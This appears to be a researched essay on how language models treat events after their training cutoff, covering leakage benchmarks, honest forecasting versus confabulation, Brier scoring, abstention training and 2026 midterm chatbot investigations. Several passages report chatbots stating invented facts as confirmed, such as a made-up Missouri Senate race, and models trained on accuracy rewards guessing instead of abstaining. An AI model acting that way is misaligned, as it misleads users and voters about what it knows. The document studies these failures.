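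A low leakage rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model declined to answer, either. The peer-reviewed version of *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) states that declining is the only valid response to these questions, but its measure counts a leak only when the model gives the correct date. A model that invented a wrong date would appear to have followed the instruction, so the 96.5% of cases in which GPT-4o didn't leak at a distance of one year could include confabulations.

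In the stock-price part of the test, the models had to pretend that it was a year earlier and predict a share price for one of seven large technology companies. A prediction within 3% of the real price counted as leakage. Warning GPT-4o not to recall the price reduced its leakage from 86.6% to 7.2%, but the average gap between its predictions and those of human analysts grew from about $72 to $491. Although a few extreme predictions could produce such a large average, the warning evidently didn't make GPT-4o forecast as an analyst would.

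Models avoided using later information more successfully by checking their answers afterwards than by being careful in advance. Liu and colleagues let the models answer, asked whether the answer used later information, and had them try again if it did. At a distance of seven days, this reduced Gemini's leakage from 97.4% to 20.0% and Claude's from 60.3% to 2.7%. These models could evidently identify a fact as too late after using it in an answer. The circuit study of abstention found a similar gap between what models can detect and what they answer.

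Withholding a known fact and admitting ignorance seem to be different skills. GPT-4o refused 99% of the questions about events after its cutoff in *LLMLagBench*, but here it revealed two-thirds of the dates when the pretended date was a week earlier.

### Newer models and newer methods

Successors to these models still leak. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (May 2026), Ding, Wu and colleagues expanded the *ExAnte* questions and used gaps of 1, 14 and 30 days.

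| Model | 1 day before | 14 days before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.8% | 76.2% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.4% | 65.7% | 62.3% |

The researchers report average leakage of 40.0%, 32.5% and 27.9% for the three gaps. These averages cover fifteen rows of results, most of them for the two small Qwen models under various prompts and kinds of training, including the researchers' own, so the figures for individual models are more useful. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely leak when the event is a month away but leak about half the time when it is the next day, while Gemini's leakage hardly depends on the gap.

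"Use only information available before May 1, 2009" led to less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and both instructions worked better before the question than after it. Ding and colleagues conclude that models respond to surface features of the prompt and have no stable notion of a cutoff. The effect of position supports this conclusion, since moving a sentence doesn't change its meaning. The difference between phrasings is less persuasive, because "Assume today is" doesn't forbid anything, and a person might also take it less strictly than "use only".

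They then trained the Qwen models to check dates, using GPT-5.4 as a teacher. Given a question, a cutoff and a candidate answer, GPT-5.4 explained which facts in the answer were from after the cutoff and gave a verdict. The Qwen models learned to reproduce these critiques, but at test time they answered questions directly without writing one. Average leakage for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 76.8% to 0.8%, though a model that declined every dated question would do just as well on this measure. Better evidence comes from a task in which the model had to write facts about a topic as of an earlier date. Leakage fell less there, from 21.8% to 14.0%, but the accuracy of the facts rose from 61.7% to 66.2%, which declining to answer wouldn't explain. When the teacher's critiques covered factual errors in general and ignored dates, leakage remained about the same, at 22.0%.

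Developers can also help a model observe a pretended cutoff without training it. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (June 2026), Asai, Lin and colleagues had models write one or two short sentences before answering. One restates the pretended cutoff, and the other mentions relevant facts with their years. They tested 900 historical events, 100 from each century from the 13th to the 21st, by asking "Has a historical event called X ever occurred?" with a pretended cutoff zero to nine years before the event. Llama 3.3 70B gave the desired answer 72.0% of the time with the basic instruction and 89.5% of the time when it wrote both sentences.

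Ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised the score on that test to 82.2%, but it lowered accuracy on questions about what would have followed if the later event were unknown. On those questions, GPT-4o chose the right answer 50.5% of the time with the basic instruction, 25.1% when told to think step by step, and 66.4% with the two sentences. Asai and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning brings up facts from after the cutoff, which then shape the answer. Liu and colleagues similarly found that thinking step by step raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's leakage at seven days from 60.3% to 68.7%.

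In the test of 900 events, the desired answer was "No". The prompt asks the model to act as an AI system with an earlier knowledge cutoff, and from such a system "No" would be a denial of the event, like ChatGPT's reply about Maduro's capture. "No" would make sense if the model were pretending to live before the event.

### A meeting that GPT-4o denied, then dated

All these tests rely on researchers knowing what a model has learned, which they often don't for events around its cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked when Joe Biden met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in 2023, the model replied that there was no public record of such a meeting. After the researchers added one line to the system prompt stating that its knowledge cutoff was November 2023, it correctly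 answered that the two men had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco.

One explanation is that the model had learned about the meeting but didn't report it because post-training had taught it that its knowledge stopped in October. If so, a model may refuse a question even when it has learned the answer. This might account for some of GPT-4o's refusals in *LLMLagBench*, though probably only those about events in the few weeks around the cutoff.

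The other explanation is that the model guessed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that the press was already discussing a visit by Xi in October 2023, and that 15 November might have been the most likely date. The new system prompt would then have removed the model's reason to abstain and led it to report an expected event as fact. The reply first describes the meeting as "planned" and then as having taken place, which slightly supports this explanation. By the definition used here, such a guess would be a confabulation even though the date was correct.

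Nothing else in the reply helps a reader choose between these explanations, and if asked whether it remembered or guessed, the model could confabulate that answer too. A better test would keep the November line in the system prompt and ask about an unscheduled event, such as OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Correct details would suggest recall. The researchers could also state a cutoff two years too late and ask about events of 2025, which the model can't have learned about. If it still supplied dates and places, the stated cutoff would be making the model more willing to answer, whether or not it also gives access to hidden knowledge.

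## What separates an honest forecast from a confabulation

If GPT-4o did guess the date of Biden's meeting with Xi, a few more words would have made the same guess honest.

An election that the favourite lost shows the difference more clearly. In late 2024, polls for Poland's 2025 presidential election put Rafał Trzaskowski ahead of Karol Nawrocki, but Nawrocki won the June run-off with 50.9% of the vote. Suppose someone asks who won, and the model has no search tool and no data from after December 2024. It could reply: "My training data ends in December 2024, so I don't know who won. I would give Trzaskowski about a 60% chance, because he led the polls then."

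| Condition for honest speculation | How the reply meets it |
|---|---|
| It says that the model doesn't know the outcome | "I don't know who won" |
| It uses the language of prediction | "I would give" |
| It gives a probability or a range | "about a 60% chance" |
| It names its basis | "he led the polls at that point" |
| It adds no detail that the basis can't support | It leaves out vote shares, turnout and regional results |

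The reply is honest even though it favours the man who lost. An answer can meet most of these conditions and still mislead the reader.

### Borderline answers

"Trzaskowski will probably win" is a prediction, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the result. Someone who read it in 2026 might conclude that Poland hadn't voted yet. Gemini and ChatGPT gave the same false impression about Trump's re-election. An honest forecast has to make clear that the outcome is missing from the model's information and that other people may already know it.

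"I think Trzaskowski won" is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, suggests "I think", "I believe" and "It might be" for a leading guess that could well be wrong. But people also use these phrases for things they half remember, so a reader may suppose that the model once saw the result. The wording "I would have expected Trzaskowski to win" prevents that misreading.

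A reader learns almost nothing from "Trzaskowski may have won", because it would be true whether his chance was 5% or 95%. A phrase such as "a slight favourite" narrows the range. An honest forecast therefore doesn't always need a figure, though a figure is easier to check later.

"I'd put him at 60%" would be hard to use if the model didn't mention the polls behind it. A reader who knows what the 60% is based on, and also knows that the race tightened in the spring, can lower it. The model could also invent the basis for its forecast. If it wrote that betting markets had Trzaskowski at 60%, and its data contained no such odds, the forecast would include a confabulation about the current evidence.

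The most deceptive case is a hedge followed by invented statistics: "I can't be certain, but Trzaskowski won the run-off with 52.7% of the vote on a turnout of 69.4%, and he carried Warsaw by 31 points." The hedge literally covers the whole sentence, but nobody arrives at 69.4% by estimating, so the reader will probably assume that the numbers came from a source and that the hedge is a formality. Turnout in the 2020 run-off was about 68%, which would justify a range such as 62 to 74% but not a figure with a decimal place. The polls can't support a margin in Warsaw either.

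OpenAI gives an extreme example of the same fault. An MD5 hash is a 32-character code that a fixed procedure computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model can recall it, but it would need to calculate the hash of "gremlin". OpenAI counts a wrong hash for "gremlin" as a violation even when the reply begins "I believe it's", although it considers the unhedged version worse. Each character can take 16 values, so a blind guess has one chance in 16³², or about 3 × 10³⁸, of being right, and "I believe" implies a much better chance than that. In a milder example from the same document, about the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, OpenAI accepts "over 100" and "100-150" but not "127".

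A very specific guess can be honest if the model is equally specific about how likely it is to be right. Someone filling in a sweepstake might ask for an exact Super Bowl score, and a model could answer, "I think the most likely score is 27–24 to the Chiefs, but I'd give it only about a 2% chance."

### What overclaiming costs

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, puts a number on the difference between a forecast and an assertion. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it is

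(*f* − *o*)²

where *f* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. (Brier's original version adds up the squares for every possible outcome, which doubles the numbers for a two-way race.)

Suppose candidate A has a 60% chance of winning. If a model states a probability *f* that A wins, its expected score is 0.6 × (1 − *f*)² + 0.4 × *f*². Asserting that A won amounts to stating a probability of 100%.

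| What the model states | Score if A won | Score if A lost | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| "A won" | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

If *p* is the true chance, the expected score can also be written as

*p* × (1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first part comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second part is a penalty for stating anything other than *p*, so a model does best by giving its actual estimate. Accuracy tests that reward any guess over an abstention have no such penalty.

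A single result can make the confabulation look better than the honest forecast. If A wins, the confabulation scores 0 and the forecast scores 0.16, where lower is better. Over 100 similar races, though, the confabulations would total about 40 and the forecasts about 24.

The score doesn't capture everything wrong with a confabulation. If A's chance is 90%, a 90% forecast has an expected score of 0.09 and a flat assertion has 0.10, which is hardly worse. But a reader who sees only flat assertions can't tell which have a 90% chance of being true and which have a 60% chance, and may need to treat the two very differently.

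The formula also assumes that the model's 60% is right. The model generates that number as text, just as it generates a turnout figure, and it can be just as arbitrary. If A's real chance is 30%, a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. We can test whether a model's percentages are right by checking many forecasts together. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-calibrated model as one that is correct about 70% of the time on questions where it reports 70% confidence. It found that the two models had much smaller calibration errors than their predecessors on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Those questions have settled answers, so the result doesn't show how well either model would forecast elections.

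Adding detail to a guess makes it much worse to state as fact. Suppose a model gives the Chiefs a 60% chance of winning the Super Bowl and, if they win, a 2% chance that the score is 25–22. The statement "The Chiefs won 25–22" then has a 1.2% chance of being true (0.6 × 0.02). Stated as fact, it has an expected Brier score of 0.988, close to the worst possible score of 1. Stated with a probability of 1.2%, it has an expected score of about 0.012.

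That tiny score doesn't show insight, because it is easy to predict that an unlikely thing won't happen. The example shows only how unjustified it is to be certain of an exact final score. Predicting a range avoids most of the problem. If 45% of Chiefs wins would be by seven points or fewer, "the Chiefs by a touchdown or less" has a 27% chance of being right, and it gives the reader most of the information an exact final score would.

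### Questions that nobody can answer

Researchers have mostly studied questions about the future as one kind of unanswerable question. A model scores well on their tests if it expresses uncertainty, whether or not it also makes a useful forecast.

*Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Known-Unknown Questions dataset (KUQ), which the circuit study of abstention later used. Of KUQ's 6,884 questions, 3,437 are unanswerable. Crowd workers wrote these and explained why each has no answer, and a majority vote of three workers confirmed the category and the explanation. The researchers chose the answerable questions from existing quiz and reading datasets because they resembled the unanswerable ones.

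The largest category, with 676 questions, covers matters of opinion. "Future Unknown" is second, with 659 questions, including "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?" The other categories cover unsolved problems, hypothetical situations, false assumptions and questions too vague to answer.

Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) describe the *SelfAware* dataset in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* They collected 2,858 candidate unanswerable questions that people had asked on websites such as Quora, kept the 1,032 that three analysts all judged unanswerable, and added 2,337 answerable questions. Of the 100 unanswerable questions they sorted by hand, 15 were about the future, such as what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050. They filed these under "Imagination".

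Both groups reported F1 scores. A model scores high if most of the questions it treats as unanswerable really are, and if it catches most of the unanswerable ones. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4 scored 0.76 on KUQ and 0.75 on a sample of 100 *SelfAware* questions. Two human volunteers averaged 0.85 on *SelfAware*, also on 100 questions, so the comparison with people is rough. Amayuelas and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which raised its KUQ score from 0.55 to 0.79 but made it slightly less accurate on answerable questions.

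These results describe models that are now about three years old, but the scoring method is still relevant because it affects what a good score means. Both papers checked replies against a list of phrases that express uncertainty. KUQ counted a reply as uncertain if it contained any of these phrases. *SelfAware* split each reply into short pieces and counted it as uncertain if one piece closely matched a listed phrase. The answer that began "I can't be certain" and went on to invent Trzaskowski's vote share would probably have passed both tests, while an honest forecast of "about 60%" might have failed if it contained none of the listed phrases.

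In *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) wanted models to explain why a question has no answer, partly because an explanation is better evidence that the model has recognised the problem. One of their examples is a question about which animal is at the top of the men's Wimbledon trophy. A good reply points out that there is no animal, only something shaped like a fruit.

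Their method needed only 20 pairs of questions written by people, five for each of four classes, one of which was "Futuristic". In each pair, one question had an answer and the other didn't. The model used these pairs as a guide to rewrite thousands of ordinary questions into unanswerable ones. The researchers then told it what was wrong with each new question and had it write a suitable reply.

The same model then rated how much each new question and reply differed from the originals. The researchers discarded the pairs that were too similar, fine-tuned the model on the rest and repeated the process up to three times. They tested Vicuna and LLaMA-2, two open models with 7 billion parameters, on two sets of 320 questions, each including 80 about the future. The training made both models better at detecting every class of unanswerable question.

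Deng and colleagues define unknown questions as ones that are objectively unanswerable, and they separate these from questions whose answers a particular model does not know. Questions about post-cutoff events belong to the second group. Millions of people know the result of Poland's election, for example. A model that had learned to respond to such questions with "this event has not happened yet" would be right to abstain but would give a false reason.

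The datasets also group together questions about the future that differ greatly in how predictable they are. Nobody can say much about which stock will perform best over the next ten years, so a model that declines to name one withholds little. The winner of next month's election is also unknown, but a model can base a forecast on polls and past results.

To forecast honestly, a model has to admit that it doesn't know what happened and still make a prediction. Newer tests such as *EvolveBench* still emphasize abstention. Forecasting tests such as *Daily Oracle* have the opposite limitation, because they require a prediction and so don't measure whether the model would have admitted that it didn't know.

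### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* of 27 October 2025 divides uncertainty about later events into outdated information, "due to the model's knowledge cutoff or rapidly changing circumstances", and "predictions of future states", where the outcome is "inherently uncertain". Poland's election fits neither description well once it is over, because the outcome is no longer uncertain and the model has no old result to go out of date. One of the suggested phrases, "If my information is up to date", would suit a stale answer about who is president, but it would make no sense before the name of an invented winner.

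The general rule is more helpful. Under it, the model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and be more explicit when the uncertainty or possible harm is greater. A guess about an election should therefore carry a clearer warning if the user is about to bet money on it.

OpenAI also ranks the possible results of answering, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The Brier score gives the same order for a two-way race if a confident answer means 100%, a hedged answer means 60% and no answer counts as 50%. The five scores are then 0, 0.16, 0.25, 0.36 and 1, where lower is better. Unlike the ranking, the scores show how far apart the results are. Moving from a hedged wrong answer to a confident wrong one worsens the score by 0.64, while moving from a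 hedged right answer to a confident right one improves it by only 0.16.

OpenAI's default for expressing probabilities differs from the conditions for an honest forecast. Under the default, the model should express its uncertainty in ordinary words unless the user or developer asks for percentages. A reasonable argument for this is that "60%" from a poorly calibrated model implies more precision than the model has. "Trzaskowski looked like a slight favourite" would satisfy both, but "It might be Trzaskowski" would satisfy only the default.

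OpenAI advises rounding uncertain numbers, but one of its own example answers gives Paraguay's population as "approximately 6,972,807".

Parts of the October text may no longer apply. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update of 18 August 2026 that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Anthropic's prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 addresses events after the cutoff more directly, telling the model neither to confirm nor to deny claims it can't verify. If a user wrote, "Nawrocki won, didn't he?", a model trained before the result should leave the claim open, even if the polls in its training data favoured Trzaskowski. A reply such as "I believe Trzaskowski won" is easier to defend under OpenAI's more general wording. Anthropic's rule against guessing at facts need not prevent forecasts, because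 a labelled forecast doesn't present a guess as a fact.

Both companies are describing how they intend their models to behave. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call OpenAI's document a "north star" that the company keeps adjusting its systems towards, and introduce tests to measure how closely the models follow it.

### Whether to forecast without being asked

People who ask "Who won?" want a result. If the model doesn't have one, it could just say "I don't know" or also give an estimate.

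The argument for giving a forecast is that abstaining can withhold useful information, especially when the race is lopsided. If the user would otherwise assume a 50% chance, a sound 60% forecast improves the expected Brier score by only 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24, while a sound 90% forecast improves it by 0.16. A model that refuses to discuss any future event withholds both forecasts, although the user loses far more without the second.

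An estimate is also more useful when the user can't look up the answer. Before the Polish vote, someone deciding whether to exchange money had to rely on forecasts, and a model could at least have reported which candidate was ahead in its data and how old that data was. A year later, the same person could find the result in seconds. A 60% guess from old polls would then be less useful than a suggestion to check the news, and it would name the wrong winner.

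For some questions, the model has nothing to base a forecast on. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has cheated on his girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive him. In the recommended reply, the assistant says it can't predict how she will respond and offers to discuss how people rebuild trust. The unacceptable reply is "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry." The assistant knows nothing about the girlfriend, so a 70% estimate would have almost as little basis as that reassurance.

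The main argument against volunteering forecasts is that people may lose track of the label marking them as forecasts. A user who reads "about a 60% chance" can repeat it as "the chatbot says Trzaskowski won." NESN made the opposite mistake when it treated the invented Super Bowl score as a forecast. The studies behind KUQ and *SelfAware* graded what models wrote, not what readers understood, so they don't show how often people overlook or forget a label.

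Users also find too many warnings annoying. In March 2026 OpenAI said that, in response to user feedback, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant "reduces unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". This doesn't mean OpenAI wanted fewer warnings about events after the cutoff, and the update was meant to reduce excessive certainty as well as excessive caution. But a developer who cuts caveats could also remove the ones that make a guess honest.

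On balance, the better default is for a model to forecast only when the event hasn't happened yet and the model has a real basis for a forecast. Otherwise, it should say that it doesn't know and point to a current source. If the event is over, a forecast is still reasonable when the user can't check what happened or asks for a guess anyway.

The label also needs to be in the same sentence as the forecast, because people quote single sentences and crop screenshots. OpenAI allows a model that is unsure about much of its reply to put the qualification near the relevant part or at the end, but a qualification at the end is easily lost. If a model writes "Based on polls from late 2024, Trzaskowski had about a 60% chance of winning", anyone who copies the sentence also copies the uncertainty. If it writes "Trzaskowski won" and adds a disclaimer two paragraphs later, people who see only the quoted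 sentence will miss the disclaimer.

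## What changes when newer facts or search are added

A well-placed label makes clear that an answer is a guess, but someone who asks who won usually wants the result. A developer can supply it by training the model on newer text, putting newer facts in the prompt, or giving the model a search tool. Each of these can replace an invented answer with a real one, but can also change how the model responds to events it still knows nothing about.

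### Training on an invented future

To test whether a model has learned new facts, researchers need facts it can't already have learned. Real changes, such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister, soon appear in the training data of newer models. Altered facts, such as the United Kingdom being in Oceania, contradict much of what a model has already learned about the country.

*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* avoids both problems by making up future events. Its benchmark, ParallelEvents, has 41 sets of linked facts about fictional events from 2030 to 2035, including a football World Cup, a British general election, an economic crisis and many natural disasters. In one, Typhoon Kael strikes Japan with 130-knot winds and causes floods in Okinawa. Annotators checked the events for contradictions and corrected about 35% of the entities by hand.

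In their training method, Synapse, GPT-4.1 receives the facts about an event and writes news articles of up to about 1,000 words. A smaller model trains on these articles by predicting the next token, as in pretraining. GPT-4.1 then writes questions, each with a preferred and a dispreferred answer. If a question concerns a fact the researchers want to insert, the preferred answer gives that fact, and the dispreferred one is outdated, invented or an unnecessary abstention. If it concerns an event they left out, or a missing detail such as the temperature on the day of a hurricane, the preferred answer is an abstention. Questions of this second kind make up 40% of the event pairs.

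The preference stage uses DPO, which gives each pair a loss that training tries to reduce:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(*P*/*P*₀ for the preferred answer) − ln(*P*/*P*₀ for the dispreferred answer)])

*P* is the probability that the model now gives the answer, *P*₀ is the probability before this stage, σ(*x*) is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), and β is 0.1. At the start, *P*/*P*₀ is 1 for both answers and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes ten times as likely and the dispreferred one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49. The formula only compares two answers to the same question and doesn't set how often the model should abstain on questions outside the training data. That depends on how the model generalises from the examples.

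### Abstention close to the new facts

The researchers inserted 542 facts about 29 events into three small models. They asked the models a set of 258 questions, called ParallelAbstain, that the models still had no basis for answering. Some were about other fictional events, set in the same years or after 2035, and the rest asked for details of the inserted events that the facts had not included. The table shows how often each model correctly abstained.

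| Model | Before training | Event data only | Event and general data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 72.5% | 74.8% |

After training on event data alone, Llama abstained on 31 fewer of the 258 questions and Olmo on 37 fewer, even though that data included the abstention pairs. The news articles may explain most of the drop. In a smaller experiment with 150 facts, Llama abstained on 82.9% of unanswerable questions before training and on 1.4% after training on the articles alone. These percentages are consistent with 58 abstentions out of 70 questions before training and one after. The Polish model that PLLuM's developers made from Mistral Small also became more likely to guess after further training.

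One likely reason is that the date stops being a useful clue. Before the training, Llama had no information about outcomes from the 2030s, so it could abstain based on the year alone. Afterwards it can answer questions about Typhoon Kael but not about another storm from the same period that the researchers left out, so the year no longer indicates which questions it can answer. Missing details about the typhoon pose a different problem, because its name is now familiar, and in the Claude experiments a familiar name could suppress a refusal even when the model lacked the fact. Separate scores for unknown events and missing details would help to test these explanations, but the researchers report only the combined figure.

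A real update probably has a similar effect. When a developer moves a model's cutoff forward by a year, the model learns some of that year's events but misses others, and it probably treats the whole year as unknown less often.

The researchers don't explain why Gemma improved. It abstained least to begin with, so it had more to learn from the abstention examples. (Gemma 3 4B also refused only 13% of post-cutoff questions in *LLMLagBench*, where the events were less obviously in the future.) The improvement could also be due to chance. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, Gemma's gain of 15 questions is about 1.4 standard errors, while the losses for Llama and Olmo are both over three.

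Adding general preference data, which covers ordinary instructions and conversation, brought Llama back to slightly above its original rate but recovered only 8 of the 37 questions for Olmo. Olmo's training made ten passes over the preference data and Llama's made five, which might have contributed to the difference.

Inserting more facts didn't necessarily weaken abstention. With 1,536 facts and event data alone, Llama abstained on 83.7% of the questions. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of abstention examples. But Llama's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 74% to 39%, so it would make a poor assistant. Adding the general data kept abstention at 83.7% and brought the IFEval score back to 72%.

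The order of training also mattered. In the 150-fact experiment, alternating between event data and general data at every step gave the best accuracy on the new events, 89.5%, but only 2.9% abstention. Training on the event data first and the general data second gave 85.6% accuracy and 82.9% abstention, although another table lists 70.0% abstention for that order. A developer who compared the versions only on accuracy on the new events would choose the one that almost never abstains.

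### Facts supplied in the prompt

Developers can also put newer facts in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Some methods follow links in a graph of facts, for example from a typhoon to the region it struck and then to that region's largest city. On ParallelEvents, these methods answered 17.1% of questions correctly and abstained on 72.5%.

The researchers call this abstention excessive because the relevant facts were present, but they also write that the methods often failed to retrieve those facts. If a fact never reached the model, abstaining was correct. The study doesn't separate these cases from those in which the model had the fact, so the 72.5% doesn't measure how often models ignore facts they have been given.

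A simpler method, IKE, supplements the prompt with the facts most similar to the question. In one version, the researchers put all 542 facts in the prompt so that retrieval couldn't fail. Llama then answered 92.9% of the questions about a single fact, 53.5% of those that required linking several facts, and 29.3% of those about an event's consequences. IKE and a similar method, ICE, abstained on 44.1% of the questions about consequences.

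Many of those abstentions are defensible. Suppose the prompt describes the typhoon and the floods, and the question is what happened to insurance premiums in Okinawa afterwards. "They probably rose" is a reasonable inference, but "They rose" states as fact something that isn't in the supplied facts. The grading required only a relevant cause and the right trend, so answers got no extra credit for including "probably". Llama scored 84.3% on these questions after Synapse training, and some of its correct answers may be guesses stated as fact.

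Training was less reliable for exact numbers. Of the questions that IKE got right and Synapse got wrong, 64.5% involved figures such as a typhoon's wind speed. A user could easily miss such an error, because the model has learned about the typhoon and only the speed is wrong. Adding ten retrieved facts to the prompt raised the trained Llama's accuracy on single facts from 87.5% to 98.5%, but its score on consequences fell from 84.3% to 76.9%.

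Supplying more information can also reduce abstention. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses TimeQA, a set of questions about who held a position or relationship at a particular time. Each question comes with a background document, and some questions have no valid answer. Asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, although she had no husband in those years. When the researchers gave a small Qwen model more facts extracted from the document, it abstained less often, including on questions where it should have abstained. TimeQA tests how well a model reads a document rather than how it handles its cutoff, but a chatbot with search results has to do the same kind of reading.

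Training the model to abstain on these questions was difficult. After reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies, the model rarely abstained if 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, but abstained every time if half were.

The reward helps explain this. Apart from a bonus for formatting, an exact answer earns 2 points and a correct "No Answer" earns 1. Suppose a model can't tell which questions are unanswerable. If *u* is the share of unanswerable questions and *p* is the model's accuracy on the others, then

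average reward for always abstaining = *u*

average reward for always answering = 2 × *p* × (1 − *u*)

With *u* at 12.4%, always answering scores higher than never answering if the model gets more than about 7% of the answerable questions right. With *u* at 50%, it has to get more than half of them right. The calculation leaves out partial credit for near misses, which makes answering somewhat more attractive. Changing the proportion of unanswerable questions can therefore switch the model between always answering and never answering without teaching it to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

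The improvement in abstention also failed to carry over to other material. Zhou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on the easier TimeQA questions made the Qwen model better at abstaining on that set, but much less likely to abstain on SQuAD v2, a reading test unrelated to dates. Of 1,531 unanswerable questions in SQuAD v2, the model declined 1,266 before the training and 11 after it. The original model was poor at telling which questions were unanswerable, however, since it also declined 1,047 that had answers.

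### Election questions put to chatbots with search

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave researchers a large practical test of chatbots, most of which can search the web. Questions about voting are difficult because the rules differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next, as ISD, a London-based research group, points out in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). ISD also warns of "data voids", subjects with so little reliable information that anyone who publishes something can influence a chatbot's answer.

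For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, a Washington Post investigation, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write guides for addresses in every US county. Of more than 3,000 guides, 48% didn't give the address's congressional district and 22% of the rest gave the wrong one, so about 11% of all the guides contained a wrong district (0.52 × 0.22). The line above *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) has the phrase "nearly 48-percent error rate", which counts missing districts as wrong ones.

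Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were each wrong for more than a fifth of the addresses. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, mainly because they usually gave no district. Omitting the district is safer than inventing one, but a reader may not notice that it is missing unless the system says so.

Another investigation, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven chatbot products on questions about candidates, polls and voting rules. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) gives the results for October. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could cause someone to miss a deadline, skip a step or go to vote on the wrong day. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four,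 and ChatGPT on one in ten. In one reply about a Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of the work through Claude's API, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The concern is reasonable because the same model can have different instructions and tools in the API than in the web version. IFPG replied that it had compared the two and found similar results.

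Other groups report very different error rates. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* describes a study by Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, in which almost 40% of eight models' election answers contained at least one factual error. IFPG found a clear factual error in only 5.1% of answers across all its questions. A Forum AI study from May, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), found a rate of nearly 36% for four chatbots. Tests from late 2025 by the States United Democracy Center, another nonprofit, found rates of 6.9% for Google AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT, according to CyberScoop (2026). These numbers are not general error rates for chatbots, because the groups used different questions, products and standards for an error. They also don't measure the rate of confabulation about events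 after a cutoff, because they count invented, outdated and copied mistakes together.

### Invented, outdated and copied errors

Individual cases from Schaul and Duncan and AFP show how varied the mistakes behind these totals are.

| Error | Chatbot | Probable kind |
|---|---|---|
| A 2026 Senate race in Missouri | ChatGPT | Invention |
| Two candidates for Wyoming state offices listed as US Senate candidates | Claude | Real names in an invented contest |
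| A retiring Maryland congressman, Steny Hoyer, listed as facing a challenger | Google AI Mode | Stale answer |
| Wrong congressional district for Burke County, Georgia | ChatGPT | Copied from a website |
| A congressman described as a former school superintendent | Claude | Confusion with another person |

The cutoff doesn't explain why ChatGPT listed a 2026 Senate race in Missouri. Senators serve six-year terms, so training data up to 2024 was enough to infer that neither of the state's seats would be up for election in 2026. The Post doesn't link the error to any website, so ChatGPT most likely invented the race, though it could have come from a page that nobody traced. The request for every race on the ballot may also have contributed, because midterm voter guides often include a Senate contest.

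In the Wyoming guide, Claude introduced the invented contest with the words "Here's what I can confirm". Both people it named were on the ballot, but one was running for state treasurer and the other for superintendent of public instruction. A reader who looked up the names would have found real candidates, which makes the error harder to spot than a made-up name.

Access to search doesn't guarantee a current answer. Google's AI Mode missed that Hoyer had announced his retirement in January, though it should have been able to find the announcement. It also placed the address in Hoyer's district instead of the neighboring one.

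The Burke County error came from myvotega.com, a small site that labels much of its content as AI-generated, so a language model may have made the original mistake. ChatGPT repeated it and cited the page, where a user who checked would have found the same wrong district. The site's owner has since corrected the error.

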